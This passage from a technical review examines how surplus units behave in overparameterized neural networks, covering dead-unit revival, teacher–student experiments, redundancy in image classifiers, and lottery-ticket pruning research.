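In another run with the same penalty, the researchers partly reset the dead units after every step. They replaced the incoming weights that controlled whether each dead unit was active with a mixture of 90% old values and 10% random noise. Almost no units remained dead, but the loss was 2.298, practically the same as before. Accuracy was 46.6%, and the difference from the earlier run was small enough to be due to chance. Reviving the units recovered none of the 0.042 that the penalty had added to the loss, so the dead units were spare as long as the penalty applied. The test does not show whether they would have been spare without it, because the penalty still discouraged the revived units from being active. The average number of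 units active per token stayed at 29.

Whitaker and Whitley revived dead units without such a penalty. After each epoch, their method removes the most negative 10% of a dead unit's incoming weights. When the inputs are positive, this raises the unit's weighted sum and can make it active again. Their fully connected networks in the table below had 1,024 units in each hidden layer.

| Network and data | Dead units, ordinary training | Dead units, with revival | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with revival |
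|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 1,010 | 3 | 53.92% | 54.38% |
| 4 hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 2,610 | 53 | 55.04% | 54.67% |
| 8 hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 6,052 | 248 | 54.08% | 54.04% |
| 8 hidden layers, CIFAR-100 | 5,454 | 78 | 20.58% | 21.84% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 1,511 | 9 | 88.75% | 89.29% |

In the eight-layer network on CIFAR-10, about 74% of the hidden units died under ordinary training, and reviving nearly all of them did not improve accuracy. The same network gained 1.3 points on CIFAR-100, and the vision transformers gained between 0.1 and 0.5 points on four data sets. So most of the dead units in these networks appear to have been spare, although a few may have been useful.

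These results are less conclusive than a comparison of training losses would be, because revived units might help a network fit its training images more closely without improving its accuracy on new ones. The method also removes weights, which could affect accuracy even if no unit revived.

For Muon, the corresponding experiment would reset the starved units and leave the updates of all the others unchanged. If the loss then fell, that would show that the model had needed those units, because the side effects of equalising every update could not explain the fall.

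## What surplus units become in small test networks and image classifiers

Reviving dead units is one way to test whether a trained network had more units than it needed. Teacher–student tests are more direct, because researchers can compare the student's weights with the teacher's to see what each surplus unit has become.

### Surplus units that fall silent

Goldt and colleagues trained student networks of K units on the outputs of teacher networks of M units. They drew a new random input at every step and added noise of variance σ² to the teacher's outputs. Most of their students used erf(x/√2), an S-shaped activation function similar to tanh.

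One set of experiments trained only the incoming weights and fixed every outgoing weight at 1 in both teacher and student. M of the student's K units each came to match one teacher unit, while the incoming weights of the other K − M shrank almost to zero. Copies would not have fitted the teacher, because a second copy with an outgoing weight of 1 would have doubled that unit's contribution.

These nearly silent units still did harm. The noise in the labels kept pushing their weights away from zero, so they added small random errors to the output. For a small learning rate η, the student's final error on new inputs is

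(σ²η/2π) × (K − M + M/√3).

If the teacher has four units, the second factor is 2.3 for a student with four units and 6.3 for a student with eight, so doubling the student's width makes the final error 2.7 times as large. Each surplus unit adds about 1.7 times as much error as a useful one, because the erf curve is steepest at zero, where the same random movement of the weights changes the output more.

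Weight decay never improved a student with surplus units in these experiments. Smaller learning rates reduced the error but required more data. But the disadvantage of surplus units depended on having plenty of examples. When Goldt and colleagues trained on a small fixed data set, the students with the lowest error were wider than the teacher.

With ReLU, the error again grew with the number of surplus units, but no unit switched off. Every student unit overlapped with some teacher unit. Halving a ReLU unit's incoming weights halves its activity, so two halved units can replace one even if outgoing weights are fixed at 1. Two erf units cannot do this, because erf is curved and halving the incoming weights does not halve the activity.

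### Surplus units that become copies

The outcome changed when Goldt and colleagues trained both layers of the erf students. With five student units and two teacher units, all five kept substantial incoming weights. Two copied one teacher unit and three copied the other, and the outgoing weights in each group added up to roughly the outgoing weight of the teacher unit they copied.

Extra width now lowered the error. For a teacher with a single unit of outgoing weight 1, the final error at small learning rates is

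σ²η/(2√3πK),

so four copies have a quarter of the error of one.

A smaller effective step explains the formula better than the account by Goldt and colleagues, who describe the copies as averaging several estimates of the same teacher unit. Dividing an outgoing weight of 1 among K copies makes each copy's gradient K times smaller, so one noisy example moves their combined output only 1/K as far. A single unit trained with a learning rate of η/K would have the same final error. Averaging helps only if the estimates have at least partly independent errors, and here all the copies learn from the same noisy label at the same step.

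Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021), in *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*, show that student units still copy teacher units when the outgoing weights are not trained. They fixed these weights at smaller values in wider students, so that their total matched the teacher's. With four student units and two teacher units, each student unit had half the outgoing weight of a teacher unit, and two student units copied each teacher unit. When the labels were noisy, the final error again fell roughly as 1/K. Wider students took longer to start specialising, but this difference disappeared when the learning rate grew in proportion to width.

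| Activation | Outgoing weights | Surplus units | Final error as width grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| erf | fixed at 1 | nearly silent | rises |
| erf | fixed, smaller in wider students | copies | falls |
| erf | trained | copies | falls |
| ReLU | fixed at 1 | share the work | rises |
| ReLU | trained | no clear copies | stays about the same |

Training may not reach a better arrangement of the units even when one exists. Large student networks with erf activations sometimes stalled with their copies unevenly divided among the teacher units. The uneven split raises the error only slightly, so the gradient that would correct it is weak. For linear students, Goldt and colleagues found a solution by fixing the outgoing weights at 1/K and training the incoming ones. Its error fell as the network got wider, and the weights stayed there when both layers were then trained. But SGD on both layers never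 found this solution from random starting weights.

### Why surplus units slow the last stage of learning

*Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* (Xu and Du, 2023) studies student networks that learn from a teacher with one ReLU unit, with the students' outgoing weights fixed at 1. A student with one unit learns the teacher exponentially fast, but with two or more units the loss falls only as 1/T³ after T steps.

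Two student units are enough to see why. Let the teacher's incoming weights be v, with length 1, and let the student's units have incoming weights

v/2 + δu and v/2 − δu,

where u is a direction of length 1 perpendicular to v. These weights add up to v, so the student's output is correct on every input that turns both units on or both off. It is wrong only on inputs that turn on one unit and not the other.

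The share of such inputs and the error on them are both proportional to δ. The squared error is therefore proportional to δ², and the loss averaged over all inputs is proportional to δ³. For normally distributed inputs and small δ, this average loss is about 0.42δ³.

A loss that grows with the cube of the separation has no curvature at δ = 0, so this direction is flat to second order. Under gradient flow the separation changes at the rate −(2/π)δ², which gives

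δ(t) = 1/(1/δ(0) + 2t/π).

If δ starts at 0.1, the loss is about 4 × 10⁻⁴. After 1,000 units of time, δ is about 0.0015 and the loss is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁹. A student with a single unit would achieve the same reduction in loss in about 12.5 units of time, because its loss grows with the square of its distance from v and therefore shrinks as e^(−t).

For smooth activation functions, the loss is even flatter along the flat direction, growing with the fourth power of the separation, as in the earlier tanh example. The separation therefore shrinks as 1/√t and the loss as 1/t². Richert and colleagues found this rate for student networks with erf activations, in simulations and in a calculation for four student units and two teacher units.

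Xu and Du prove the 1/T³ rate for any number of surplus units and random starting weights. The units first turn towards the teacher's direction and then grow together. In the last stage, the length of each unit's weight vector stays between a quarter and four times an equal share of the teacher's length, so training switches none of them off. Convergence is still exponential if all units start out identical or all point exactly along the teacher's weight vector v, but random starting weights have zero probability of meeting either condition.

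The proof assumes extremely small starting weights, with a bound that shrinks as n^(−4226) for n units. The slowdown also appeared in the experiments with ordinary starting weights.

This result applies to the loss averaged over all possible inputs. With a finite training set, the separation eventually becomes so small that every example turns both units on or both off. The two units then receive identical gradients, so their separation stops changing. The training loss can then fall exponentially, but a small error remains on new inputs that turn on only one of the two units.

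### Surplus units that help training succeed

Slow final convergence matters less if a narrower student would have got stuck earlier. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) examines how ReLU students with fixed outgoing weights fail to learn teachers whose units have perpendicular weights. In the failed runs, one or more student units point away from the teacher units they should match. The other student units tilt to compensate for the error, removing the gradient that would otherwise turn the reversed units round.

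One extra unit makes the minima with a single reversed unit unstable. With 17 teacher units and 18 student units, minima with two to six reversed units still trapped some runs, but far fewer. Huang (2026), in *Mean-Field Analysis of Loss Landscapes in Overparameterized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, gives the success rates for 10,000 random starts at each size:

| Teacher units | Success with equal width | Success with one extra unit |
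|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86.1% | 99.7% |
| 12 | 45.1% | 91.4% |
| 17 | 13.2% | 57.5% |
| 19 | 7.4% | 44.2% |

In another test, Huang forced the incoming weights of every student unit to have length 1. With 19 student units and 17 teacher units, the best runs matched all 17 teacher units, but a substantial error remained because the two surplus units could not shrink to zero. A surplus unit therefore helps only if training can later shrink it or give it part of another unit's computation.

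### Recovering the teacher from wide students

If a wide student fits its teacher exactly, it contains each teacher unit at least once, possibly with its signs reversed. Its other units are redundant in ways described earlier: further copies, constant units, or identical units whose outgoing weights cancel. In principle, one can remove these surplus units and recover the teacher. *Expand-and-Cluster* turns this into a practical method.

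ReLU, GELU, SiLU and softplus allow one more kind of group. For all four, σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, so two units with opposite incoming weights can add a purely linear function to the output. Such a pair can also correct a unit that has copied a teacher unit's incoming weights with the opposite sign, since σ(−z) + z = σ(z).

In practice no student fits the teacher perfectly, so surplus units are hard to recognise from one training run. The method therefore trains several students from different starting weights and groups units with similar incoming weights across all of them. Units that match the teacher recur across students, whereas the incoming weights of units that cancel one another point in different directions each time. The method keeps one unit from each large, tight group, corrects the linear part of the output and trains the reduced network a little further.

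The researchers tried this on 150 artificial teachers with two to eight units, designed to be hard to learn. Using students four times as wide as the teacher, they recovered 118 of the teachers almost to the limits of numerical precision. Of the recovered networks, 111 had exactly as many units as the teacher, and the other seven had at most four extra.

The method also worked on small image classifiers. One teacher had 128 tanh units and was trained to recognise handwritten digits. The method produced a network of about 133 units from 512-unit students trained to reproduce the teacher's output scores. Standard pruning methods could not reach the teacher's size with an equally low error. The method did worst on a ReLU teacher with 64 units trained on CIFAR-10, where it kept about 123 of the students' 256 units.

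These students contained their teacher's compact solution, but all of them still had surplus units after training. Finding those units required comparing several networks.

### Counting spare units in image classifiers

Classifiers trained on photographs have no teacher network to be compared with, so Casper and colleagues measured how the number of spare units changed with width in AlexNet, ResNet and Inception-v3. The largest versions of Inception-v3 were too big for the available hardware, so they widened only one layer of that model.

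The number of prunable units was how many randomly chosen units could be set to zero, without retraining the network, before 20% of the test images received a different label. The number of redundant units in a layer was its total number of units minus the number of independent patterns needed to account for 95% of the variation in its activities. For example, if a layer of 512 filters needs 200 patterns, 312 filters count as redundant.

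The gain is the factor by which the number of redundant or prunable units grows when the network's width doubles. A gain of 2 means that the share of these units stays the same, which is the expected result for untrained networks with random weights. After training, the gain was above 2 in every setting except for redundant units in Inception-v3 and prunable units in ResNet-56 networks trained on random labels.

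Even when the gain is above 2, a wider network can have more non-redundant units than a narrow one. Suppose a layer of 100 units has 40 redundant units and the gain is 2.3. After two doublings, to 400 units, about 212 are redundant and 188 are not. The redundant share has risen from 40% to 53%, but the number of non-redundant units has roughly tripled. Casper and colleagues consistently found that the numbers of non-prunable and non-redundant units also increased with width, but more slowly than the numbers of prunable and redundant units.

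The counts can also miss spare capacity. If the correct label equals both the first input and the parity of the other ten inputs (whether an odd or even number of them are 1), one unit could read the label from the first input. A network that computes the parity instead could use 1,024 units, one for each combination of the ten inputs, and need them all for that calculation.

### Starting weights decide which kind appears

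The variance of the starting weights strongly affected which kind of spare unit developed. Casper and colleagues trained AlexNets that differed only in width and in whether they started from Glorot (Xavier) weights or the larger He weights. With one initialisation, wider networks became much more resistant to the removal of random units, while correlations between units rose only slightly. With the other, resistance improved much less and the units became far more correlated. Drawing the weights from a uniform instead of a normal distribution made little difference.

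In small ReLU networks trained on random inputs with 10,000 dimensions, the smallest starting weights produced the largest number of redundant units. This fits the earlier finding that units starting from small weights gather in a few directions. With ten-dimensional inputs, the scale of the starting weights made little difference, so the effect also depends on the data.

Dropout, weight decay and data augmentation had only modest effects on either count. Casper and colleagues also multiplied the learning rate and batch size by the same factor, which had no visible effect. The strength of SGD's noise depends on the ratio between the two, so this test left it roughly unchanged. The result therefore need not conflict with the experiments on stochastic collapse, where higher learning rates left fewer independent units.

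Networks trained on random labels also developed redundant units, with a gain above 2. Those of standard width or more fitted at least 99% of the training labels, but random labels contain nothing that could help a network classify new images. A network can therefore develop redundant units without predicting well.

### Copies whose errors average out

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, found one way redundant units could improve predictions. In each test, they kept a random group of units in the last hidden layer of a wide classifier, set the others to zero and measured the accuracy without retraining.

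In a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, about 100 randomly chosen units from a layer of 512 were enough to classify almost every training image correctly. About 200 of 1,024 were enough on CIFAR-100, and about 50 of 512 were enough to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. The layers thus held roughly five to ten groups of units, each of which could classify the training set about as well as the whole layer. Doimo and colleagues call these groups clones.

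Groups of units, called clones, duplicate each other here without any single unit needing to copy another. Linear combinations of the activities in one clone predict the activities of the whole layer almost perfectly. The small remaining errors are nearly uncorrelated, so two clones carry the same information with independent noise.

If m clones each add independent noise with a standard deviation of s, averaging them reduces the noise's standard deviation to s/√m. This would explain why the part of the test error that a very large ensemble of networks could remove fell approximately as one over the square root of the width. For example, if the ensemble has an error of 4% and a network with 128 final units has 5%, a network with 512 should have about 4.5%.

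The strongest evidence is that groups of units taken from one wide network followed the same curve. In the CIFAR-10 network, a random group of 128 units made no errors on the training images but more errors on test images than the full layer did. The other 384 units were therefore not needed to classify the training images, but they helped with new ones.

The shape of the curve is weaker evidence because independent noise does not always produce it. Doimo and colleagues mention earlier work by Geiger and colleagues, in which the excess error of networks trained without weight decay fell as one over the width.

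Clones appeared only under certain conditions:

- The network needed weight decay. Without it, the errors of different groups stayed correlated.
- It had to classify every training image correctly. In the Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10, the correlations fell until the training error reached zero at around epoch 160. Over the next 20 epochs, random groups of 128 and 256 units also reached zero training error, and the test error improved slightly.
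- The network as a whole had to be wide. Widening only the last layer of a narrow network did not create clones, but widening the earlier layers could do so even if the last layer stayed the same size.

ResNet-50 did not meet the second condition on ImageNet, since even the widest version, with 8,192 units in its last hidden layer (four times the usual number), misclassified about 8% of the training images. Doimo and colleagues found no clones in that version, and even 4,096 of its units could not reproduce the activities of the rest. In the ImageNet networks of Casper and colleagues, the number of redundant units grew only about as fast as the network. Even a very wide layer may therefore contain no clones when the task is hard enough.

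Random groups of units can also be enough for tasks the network was not trained on. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which Nanda and colleagues used random subsets of units from the intermediate layers of pretrained networks and found that accuracy on such tasks hardly fell.

### Silent, copied or sharing the work

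In the teacher–student experiments, the outcome seemed to depend on the type of unit and its outgoing weights. Surplus units fell silent when one unit was enough to match a teacher unit and the outgoing weights could not shrink to let a second contribute. S-shaped units became copies when their outgoing weights could adjust, or were so small that matching a teacher unit took several of them. ReLU units can divide a teacher unit's contribution by scaling their incoming weights, and in students with fixed outgoing weights they did so without any clear one-to-one match.

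In image classifiers, silent units are harder to tell apart from copies. A network may still work after losing many random units because it has silent units or because it has copies. Suppose every feature in the last hidden layer has 100 equal copies. Removing half the units at random roughly halves every output score, and the highest score usually stays the highest, so most labels do not change. Casper and colleagues would count those units as prunable even though all of them are active. Identifying the silent units requires measuring each unit's own contribution, as in the earlier experiments with Adam and weight decay.

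In the erf students trained on noisy labels, error rose with width when the surplus units were nearly silent and fell when they were active copies. The clones in image classifiers were also active. In these cases, extra width improved predictions because the surplus units reduced noise, not because they switched off.

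## Pruning and lottery tickets: whether training selects a subnetwork

Casper and colleagues deleted whole units at random. Pruning methods more often remove individual weights, starting with those closest to zero. Researchers have long been able to remove more than 90% of a trained network's weights this way with little loss of accuracy. But when they retrained the pruned network from new random weights, it usually learned more slowly and ended up less accurate, so the removed weights seemed to be useful during training.

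### How to find a winning ticket

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that a pruned network could learn as well as the full one if its remaining weights went back to their original starting values. Their procedure, iterative magnitude pruning, works as follows:

1. Choose random starting weights and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. Set the smallest 20% of the remaining weights to zero permanently.
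4. Return the other weights to their saved starting values and repeat from step 2.

About 21% of the weights remain after seven rounds, and about 3.5% after fifteen.

Frankle and Carbin call a subnetwork a winning ticket if it can match the full network's accuracy in no more training steps. Their first test used a network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units and 266,000 weights, trained to recognise handwritten digits. Pruned to 21% of its weights, the network reached its lowest loss on held-out examples 38% sooner than the full network. Accuracy peaked at 13.5% of the weights, about 0.3 percentage points above the full network's. At 3.6%, the pruned network performed about as well as the full one.

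As a control, they kept the same connections but drew new random starting weights. With 21% of the weights remaining, this network took 2.5 times as long as the winning ticket to reach its lowest held-out loss, and was half a percentage point less accurate. The pattern of connections alone therefore did not explain the ticket's success. The winning weights also moved further during training than the other weights did, so they had not started out almost trained.

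Small convolutional networks gave similar results on CIFAR-10. Pruning raised their test accuracy by up to 3.5 points, and accuracy stayed above its original level until about 2% of the weights were left.

### The hypothesis and the conjecture

The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large network with random weights contains a sparse subnetwork that can train to the same accuracy by itself. In what they described as an untested conjecture, Frankle and Carbin also proposed that SGD finds and trains such a subnetwork within the full network, and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidates.

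There is much more evidence for the hypothesis than for the conjecture. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) concludes that the hypothesis holds broadly, but points out that researchers found the tickets by training the full network first. In their 2026 paper on overparameterization, Martinelli and colleagues collected more than 30 statements from papers and websites that explain the success of large networks by their many subnetworks. Some of these statements treated the conjecture as an established result.

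Iterative pruning tests the conjecture only indirectly, because every round after the first trains a network that has already lost weights. Frankle and Carbin also tried pruning once, after one training run. In the digit network, the resulting subnetworks learned faster than the full network when they kept between about 18% and 68% of the weights, and they were more accurate down to about 5%. The final weights of one ordinary run therefore contain a lot of information about which connections would suffice. We would expect this if training strengthens a useful subnetwork, but the result does not show that the other connections had no effect on the run.

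### Larger networks and rewinding

The original procedure often failed in deeper networks. With a standard learning rate of 0.1, it found no winning tickets in VGG-19, an image classifier with 20 million weights. Resetting the pruned network to its starting weights worked no better than giving it new random ones. When Frankle and Carbin raised the learning rate gradually over the first 10,000 steps, they found tickets with as little as 1.5% of the weights. In a small ResNet-18, they found none at a learning rate of 0.1, even with the gradual increase, but they did find some at 0.03.

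The starting values also mattered less under moderate pruning. Liu and colleagues had found that VGG-19 could lose up to 80% of its weights and still reach its original accuracy when trained from new random values. Frankle and Carbin confirmed this and found that the original values mattered only when they removed more weights. Lucky starting values are therefore not needed to explain much of VGG-19's surplus.

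*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) extended the method to much larger networks by rewinding the weights to their values early in training instead of to their initial random values. It also offered an explanation for why this helps, based on how sensitive training is to SGD noise.

Researchers measure this sensitivity by training two copies of a network from the same weights but with different random batches, then calculating the loss at points on the straight line between their final weights. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) calls the starting weights stable if the loss rises by less than a small tolerance along this line. The 2019 study found that pruned networks matched the full network's accuracy only when they were stable in this sense. Small networks could be stable from the start, but larger ones became stable only after some training.

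In the larger networks, the ticket starts from values reached after all the weights have trained together for a while, which complicates the idea of a lucky start. The random initial weights may also contain a winning ticket, but the method did not find one there.

Finding tickets takes a lot of computation, since Frankle and Carbin had to train each network 15 or more times. Methods that need less computation choose at the start which weights to remove, but *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (Arora and Teuscher, 2025) reports that these methods lose considerable accuracy in very sparse networks.

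### Good subnetworks without training

A stronger version of the hypothesis holds that some subnetworks perform well before training. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) describes the best-known example, in which Ramanujan and colleagues found a subnetwork of an untrained Wide ResNet-50 that matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet. They chose which weights to keep but did not change their values.

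Malach and colleagues proved in 2020 that such subnetworks exist in sufficiently large random ReLU networks. Pensia and colleagues then reduced the required size by building each target weight from a sum of random numbers. For example, if the target weight is 0.30 and the random values are 0.62, −0.35, 0.18, −0.81 and 0.47, keeping 0.47, 0.18 and −0.35 gives exactly 0.30. Each additional random value doubles the number of subsets, so the number of values needed grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision.

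Removing whole units is much less flexible than removing individual weights. *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning* (Ferré, Giroire and colleagues, 2026) studies how large a random network must be for pruning to approximate one ReLU unit, with d inputs and no bias, within an error ε. Deleting individual weights requires at most on the order of d·log(1/ε) units. Deleting only whole units requires at least on the order of d/ε, or a number exponential in d if that is smaller. With 100 inputs and an error of 0.0001, these formulas give about 900 and 1,000,000 units, ignoring constant factors.

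Deleting single incoming weights makes it easier to match the target function than deleting whole units, because it can change where a ReLU unit bends. Along a line of inputs, the target function bends at one point, while each random unit bends somewhere else. If only whole units can be deleted, the remaining units must include one that bends very close to the target's bend, and all their other bends must cancel out.

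These theorems prove only that good untrained subnetworks exist. A common search method, edge-popup, leaves the weights fixed and trains a score for each one, then keeps the weights with the highest scores. *Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026) reports that finding such subnetworks reliably remains difficult. Ordinary training changes the weights themselves, so a successful search over scores is not evidence that ordinary training performs the same search.

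### Whether a winning start is enough

If training simply selected a good subnetwork, adding units to a network that already contains one should do no harm. Martinelli and colleagues tested this with a teacher network that had two inputs and four ReLU units. They trained 100 four-unit students from random weights, and seven learned the teacher exactly. They then added one randomly initialised unit to the starting weights of each of these seven students, with 30 random draws for each.

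Only about 65% of the five-unit networks succeeded. The winning start still helped, since only 7% of random four-unit starts had worked, but one extra unit could prevent the other four from reaching a solution they had reached alone.

The extra unit interferes with the winning subnetwork's training by changing the error. Suppose the target for some input is 3 and the subnetwork outputs 2. The error is −1, so gradient descent raises the subnetwork's output. If an added unit contributes 4, the total output is 6 and the error becomes +3. Gradient descent now lowers the subnetwork's output, with a gradient three times as large.

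A second test used winning tickets from Conv-6, one of Frankle and Carbin's convolutional networks, on CIFAR-10. Martinelli and colleagues restored some of the deleted connections and chose their starting values to turn the ticket's first gradient as far as possible from its usual direction. They then trained the whole network normally. Test accuracy fell at nearly all levels of pruning but rose at the most extreme levels, perhaps because the restored connections added capacity the network lacked.

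When the restored connections had random values, the networks did about as well as the original tickets, or slightly better. Martinelli and colleagues acknowledge that these tickets were robust to ordinary random connections, but argue that one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that containing a winning ticket guarantees success. The random test is more relevant to practical networks, but it doesn't establish how often the rest of the network interferes.

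Their explanation is that the useful subnetwork must converge to a solution and all the other weights must converge to a state where they have no influence. The conjecture leaves out the second requirement. A large network can fail because its surplus units never become harmless, even if it contains four units that would have succeeded alone.

Training the five-unit network can succeed even if the surplus unit still has influence, because that unit could end up as a duplicate of one of the other four. But it still has to become redundant in some way, and the starting weights of the other four do not ensure this.

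### Why counting subnetworks fails

The lottery analogy also implies how quickly failures should become rarer as networks get wider. If four-unit networks fail with probability p, and every four-unit subnetwork of a wider network is an independent attempt, the wider network should fail with probability at most p raised to the number of such subnetworks. That number is 5 for a network of five units, 15 for six and 35 for seven.

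Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,000 networks at each width from four to seven units. The failure rate fell as width increased, but far more slowly than this rule predicts. They also considered two other rules, one that counts only subnetworks sharing no units as separate attempts, and one that counts each unit as a separate attempt to learn one feature. The table shows what each rule would predict if 80% of four-unit networks failed, a figure chosen here for illustration.

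| What counts as an independent attempt | Failures with 5 units | With 6 units | With 7 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every four-unit subnetwork | 33% | 3.5% | 0.04% |
| Each unit | 53% | 32% | 17% |
| Subnetworks that share no units | 76% | 72% | 68% |

The measured failure rates were between the predictions of the last two rules. Counting every combination of individual connections, which is closer to Frankle and Carbin's definition of a ticket, gives an even steeper fall than the first row does.

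The subnetworks are not independent attempts, partly because they overlap. Any two different four-unit subnetworks of a five-unit network share three units, so they are nearly the same attempt. Even subnetworks that share no units affect each other's gradients through the shared error. Martinelli and colleagues instead attribute the benefit of width to the escape dimensions described earlier.

The experiment covers one small task and four widths, so it cannot establish a general law, but it does rule out the simplest combinatorial version of the lottery argument for this task. A different definition of a ticket, for example as a single unit, could still lead to a slower rate.

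### A race between units

Pinson (2026), in *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, treats single units as the candidates for selection and explains how small initial differences between them could determine which become large. The analysis covers binary classifiers with one hidden layer of ReLU units.

A ReLU unit learns only from the examples that activate it. Early in training, while the errors have barely changed, these examples determine a target direction for the unit's incoming weights. Let A be the product of the sizes of the unit's incoming and outgoing weights, and let δ be the angle between its incoming weights and the target direction. During this period, A grows at a rate proportional to A·cos δ.

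Growth is therefore exponential, and faster for better-aligned units. If a perfectly aligned unit grows as eᵗ, units 20 and 60 degrees away from the target grow as e^(0.94t) and e^(0.5t), assuming their angles stay the same. If these two units start at the same size, the 20-degree unit is about 81 times as large as the 60-degree unit at t = 10. In practice the 60-degree unit also turns towards the target, which reduces the gap.

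As the largest units correct the error, the gradients shrink for every unit with the same target direction, so units that are still small may stop growing before they contribute much. Earlier work emphasised that small units turn before they grow. Pinson adds that some units start growing before others have finished turning, which gives them a lasting lead.

The derivation assumes very small starting weights, small training steps and outgoing weights that have already aligned. It also assumes that the same examples keep activating each unit. These assumptions stop holding as the loss falls, because biases grow and target directions can change. Groups of units also learn at different speeds, so pruning small units too early could remove a group that is about to learn something useful.

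Pinson tested the account on 250 units trained to separate pictures of aeroplanes and cats from pictures of cars and birds. With 200 images and very small starting weights, merging almost parallel units left 150 units and raised the loss by only 0.1%. When the starting weights had the more usual standard deviation of 0.01, merging units affected the loss with both 200 and 2,000 images. A unit's early alignment helped predict its final size in all three cases, but only in the first did training leave many units that could be merged with little effect on the loss.

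Pinson presents the race between units as the mechanism behind the lottery ticket conjecture. Martinelli and colleagues reply that this redefines a ticket as a single unit instead of a set of connections, and that units can be analysed separately only under special conditions. The two accounts agree more than this exchange suggests, because a unit's success in the race depends on the rest of the network. A unit that could learn a feature on its own may stay small because another unit has already learned it.

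### Compressing a wide network before training

*A Universal Compression Theory for Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Neural Scaling Laws* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves that a much smaller network can reproduce the training of a wide one. The method relies on the fact that swapping two units in a layer leaves the output unchanged. In a very wide layer, many units also start with similar weights, so a few can represent the whole group.

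For example, suppose five tanh units have incoming weights 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, and each has an outgoing weight of 1. Keeping only the units at 0.98, 1.00 and 1.02, with outgoing weights of 1.25, 2.5 and 1.25, preserves the total outgoing weight, the weighted average of the incoming weights and the weighted average of their squares. At an input of 1, the output changes by only about two billionths.

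Wang and colleagues reduce the error by matching more of these averages, called moments. They then apply the argument to training. SGD and Adam update all units by the same rule, so reordering the units in the starting network also leaves the trained network's prediction unchanged. A compressed set of starting weights with the same moments therefore leads to almost the same final prediction.

A unit that represents 2.5 original units receives a gradient 2.5 times too large. Dividing the gradient by 2.5 corrects this. With Adam, which already rescales gradients, the correction made no visible difference in the experiments.

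If a layer has d units with k weights each, the compressed layer needs on the order of (log(d/ε))ᵏ units for an error of ε. For fixed k, this polylogarithmic width becomes a vanishing fraction of d as the layer widens. Wang and colleagues prove that no general method can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

The layer may have to be extremely wide before the formula predicts any compression. Ignoring constants and the error term, a layer of 10,000 units with three weights each would compress to about 780 units. With ten weights each, the formula gives more than four billion units, and the original layer would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ units before the formula gave a smaller one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many weights per unit are a problem, and suggest that real data may have a simpler structure that reduces the effective number of weights.

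The theorem also assumes that the starting weights are bounded and that the final prediction depends on them smoothly enough for a Taylor series to describe it. The smoothness assumption excludes ReLU, although the method worked for ReLU networks in experiments. In one of these, Wang and colleagues compressed a network from 10,000 to 1,000 units and trained both versions on a function of two inputs. The two networks' losses were almost indistinguishable throughout training, whereas a network of 1,000 units chosen at random from the wide one behaved differently. It is not yet known how far this method can shrink the layers of deep networks.

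This result is compatible with the failures that Martinelli and colleagues observed. The compressed network keeps a summary of all the units, including those that might interfere, so it should fail whenever the wide network fails, whereas a winning ticket leaves the other weights out. The compressed network also gives the kept units new outgoing weights, while Frankle and Carbin found their subnetworks by deleting connections and restoring the remaining weights to their original values.

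The theorem also doesn't rule out a race between units, because units that start close together can follow similar paths whether they win or lose. But a race amplifies small differences in alignment, so the compressed network may have to match more moments to follow it accurately.

A wide layer that can be compressed before training can be replaced by a smaller one, even if none of its units are idle. Its units can all stay active and slightly different from one another throughout training, while a smaller set trains in nearly the same way. The spare capacity comes from the crowded starting weights, so training does not have to remove it.

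### What pruning reveals about training

Pruning can remove many weights without removing any units. In Frankle and Carbin's digit network, each unit in the first hidden layer starts with 784 incoming weights, one for each pixel. If 21% of these weights remain and are spread evenly, each unit still has about 165. All 300 units could still compute different functions that the network needs, so a sparse network can have its full effective width.

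A small weight can still be important. Rescaling a ReLU unit can shrink its incoming weights without changing the network's output, but it makes magnitude pruning more likely to remove them. Magnitude pruning can also keep redundant units, because two copies of a unit may both have large weights.

Winning tickets are also trained again after pruning, which can compensate for lost connections. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) gives an example using a network with one hidden ReLU layer, which learns whether any of several groups of four inputs is entirely switched on. After training, Bebchuk and Shavit kept only the largest 25% of the hidden layer's incoming weights.

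| State of the network in one run | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full network after training | 97.8% |
| Trained network with only the largest 25% of weights | 72.5% |
| Same connections at their starting values | 85.6% |
| Same connections after training again | 96.3% |

The removed weights were in use at the end of the first training run, since deleting them lowered performance by 25 points. The pruned network still learned the task almost as well when retrained from the original starting values. It often represented the same groups of inputs in different units, so it had learned a different solution rather than isolating the full network's.

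Because the task was simple, Bebchuk and Shavit could also follow how the full network learned. Some weight patterns were close to a useful form at the start. Training completed some of these and discarded others, especially in units that already represented several groups. This is evidence of selection, but the selected patterns had to work together and did not form a subnetwork that trained on its own.

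If deleting weights leaves the output unchanged without further training or adjustment, that is stronger evidence that they are idle. It still does not show that training made them idle, because they may have had little effect from the start. Showing that requires comparing the network at different times, as Sager and colleagues did when they tracked how many units their addition network used. A pruning test at the end of that run could have found the nearly unused units, but the earlier measurement was needed to show that the network had once used them.

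## Extra width and extra layers in language models

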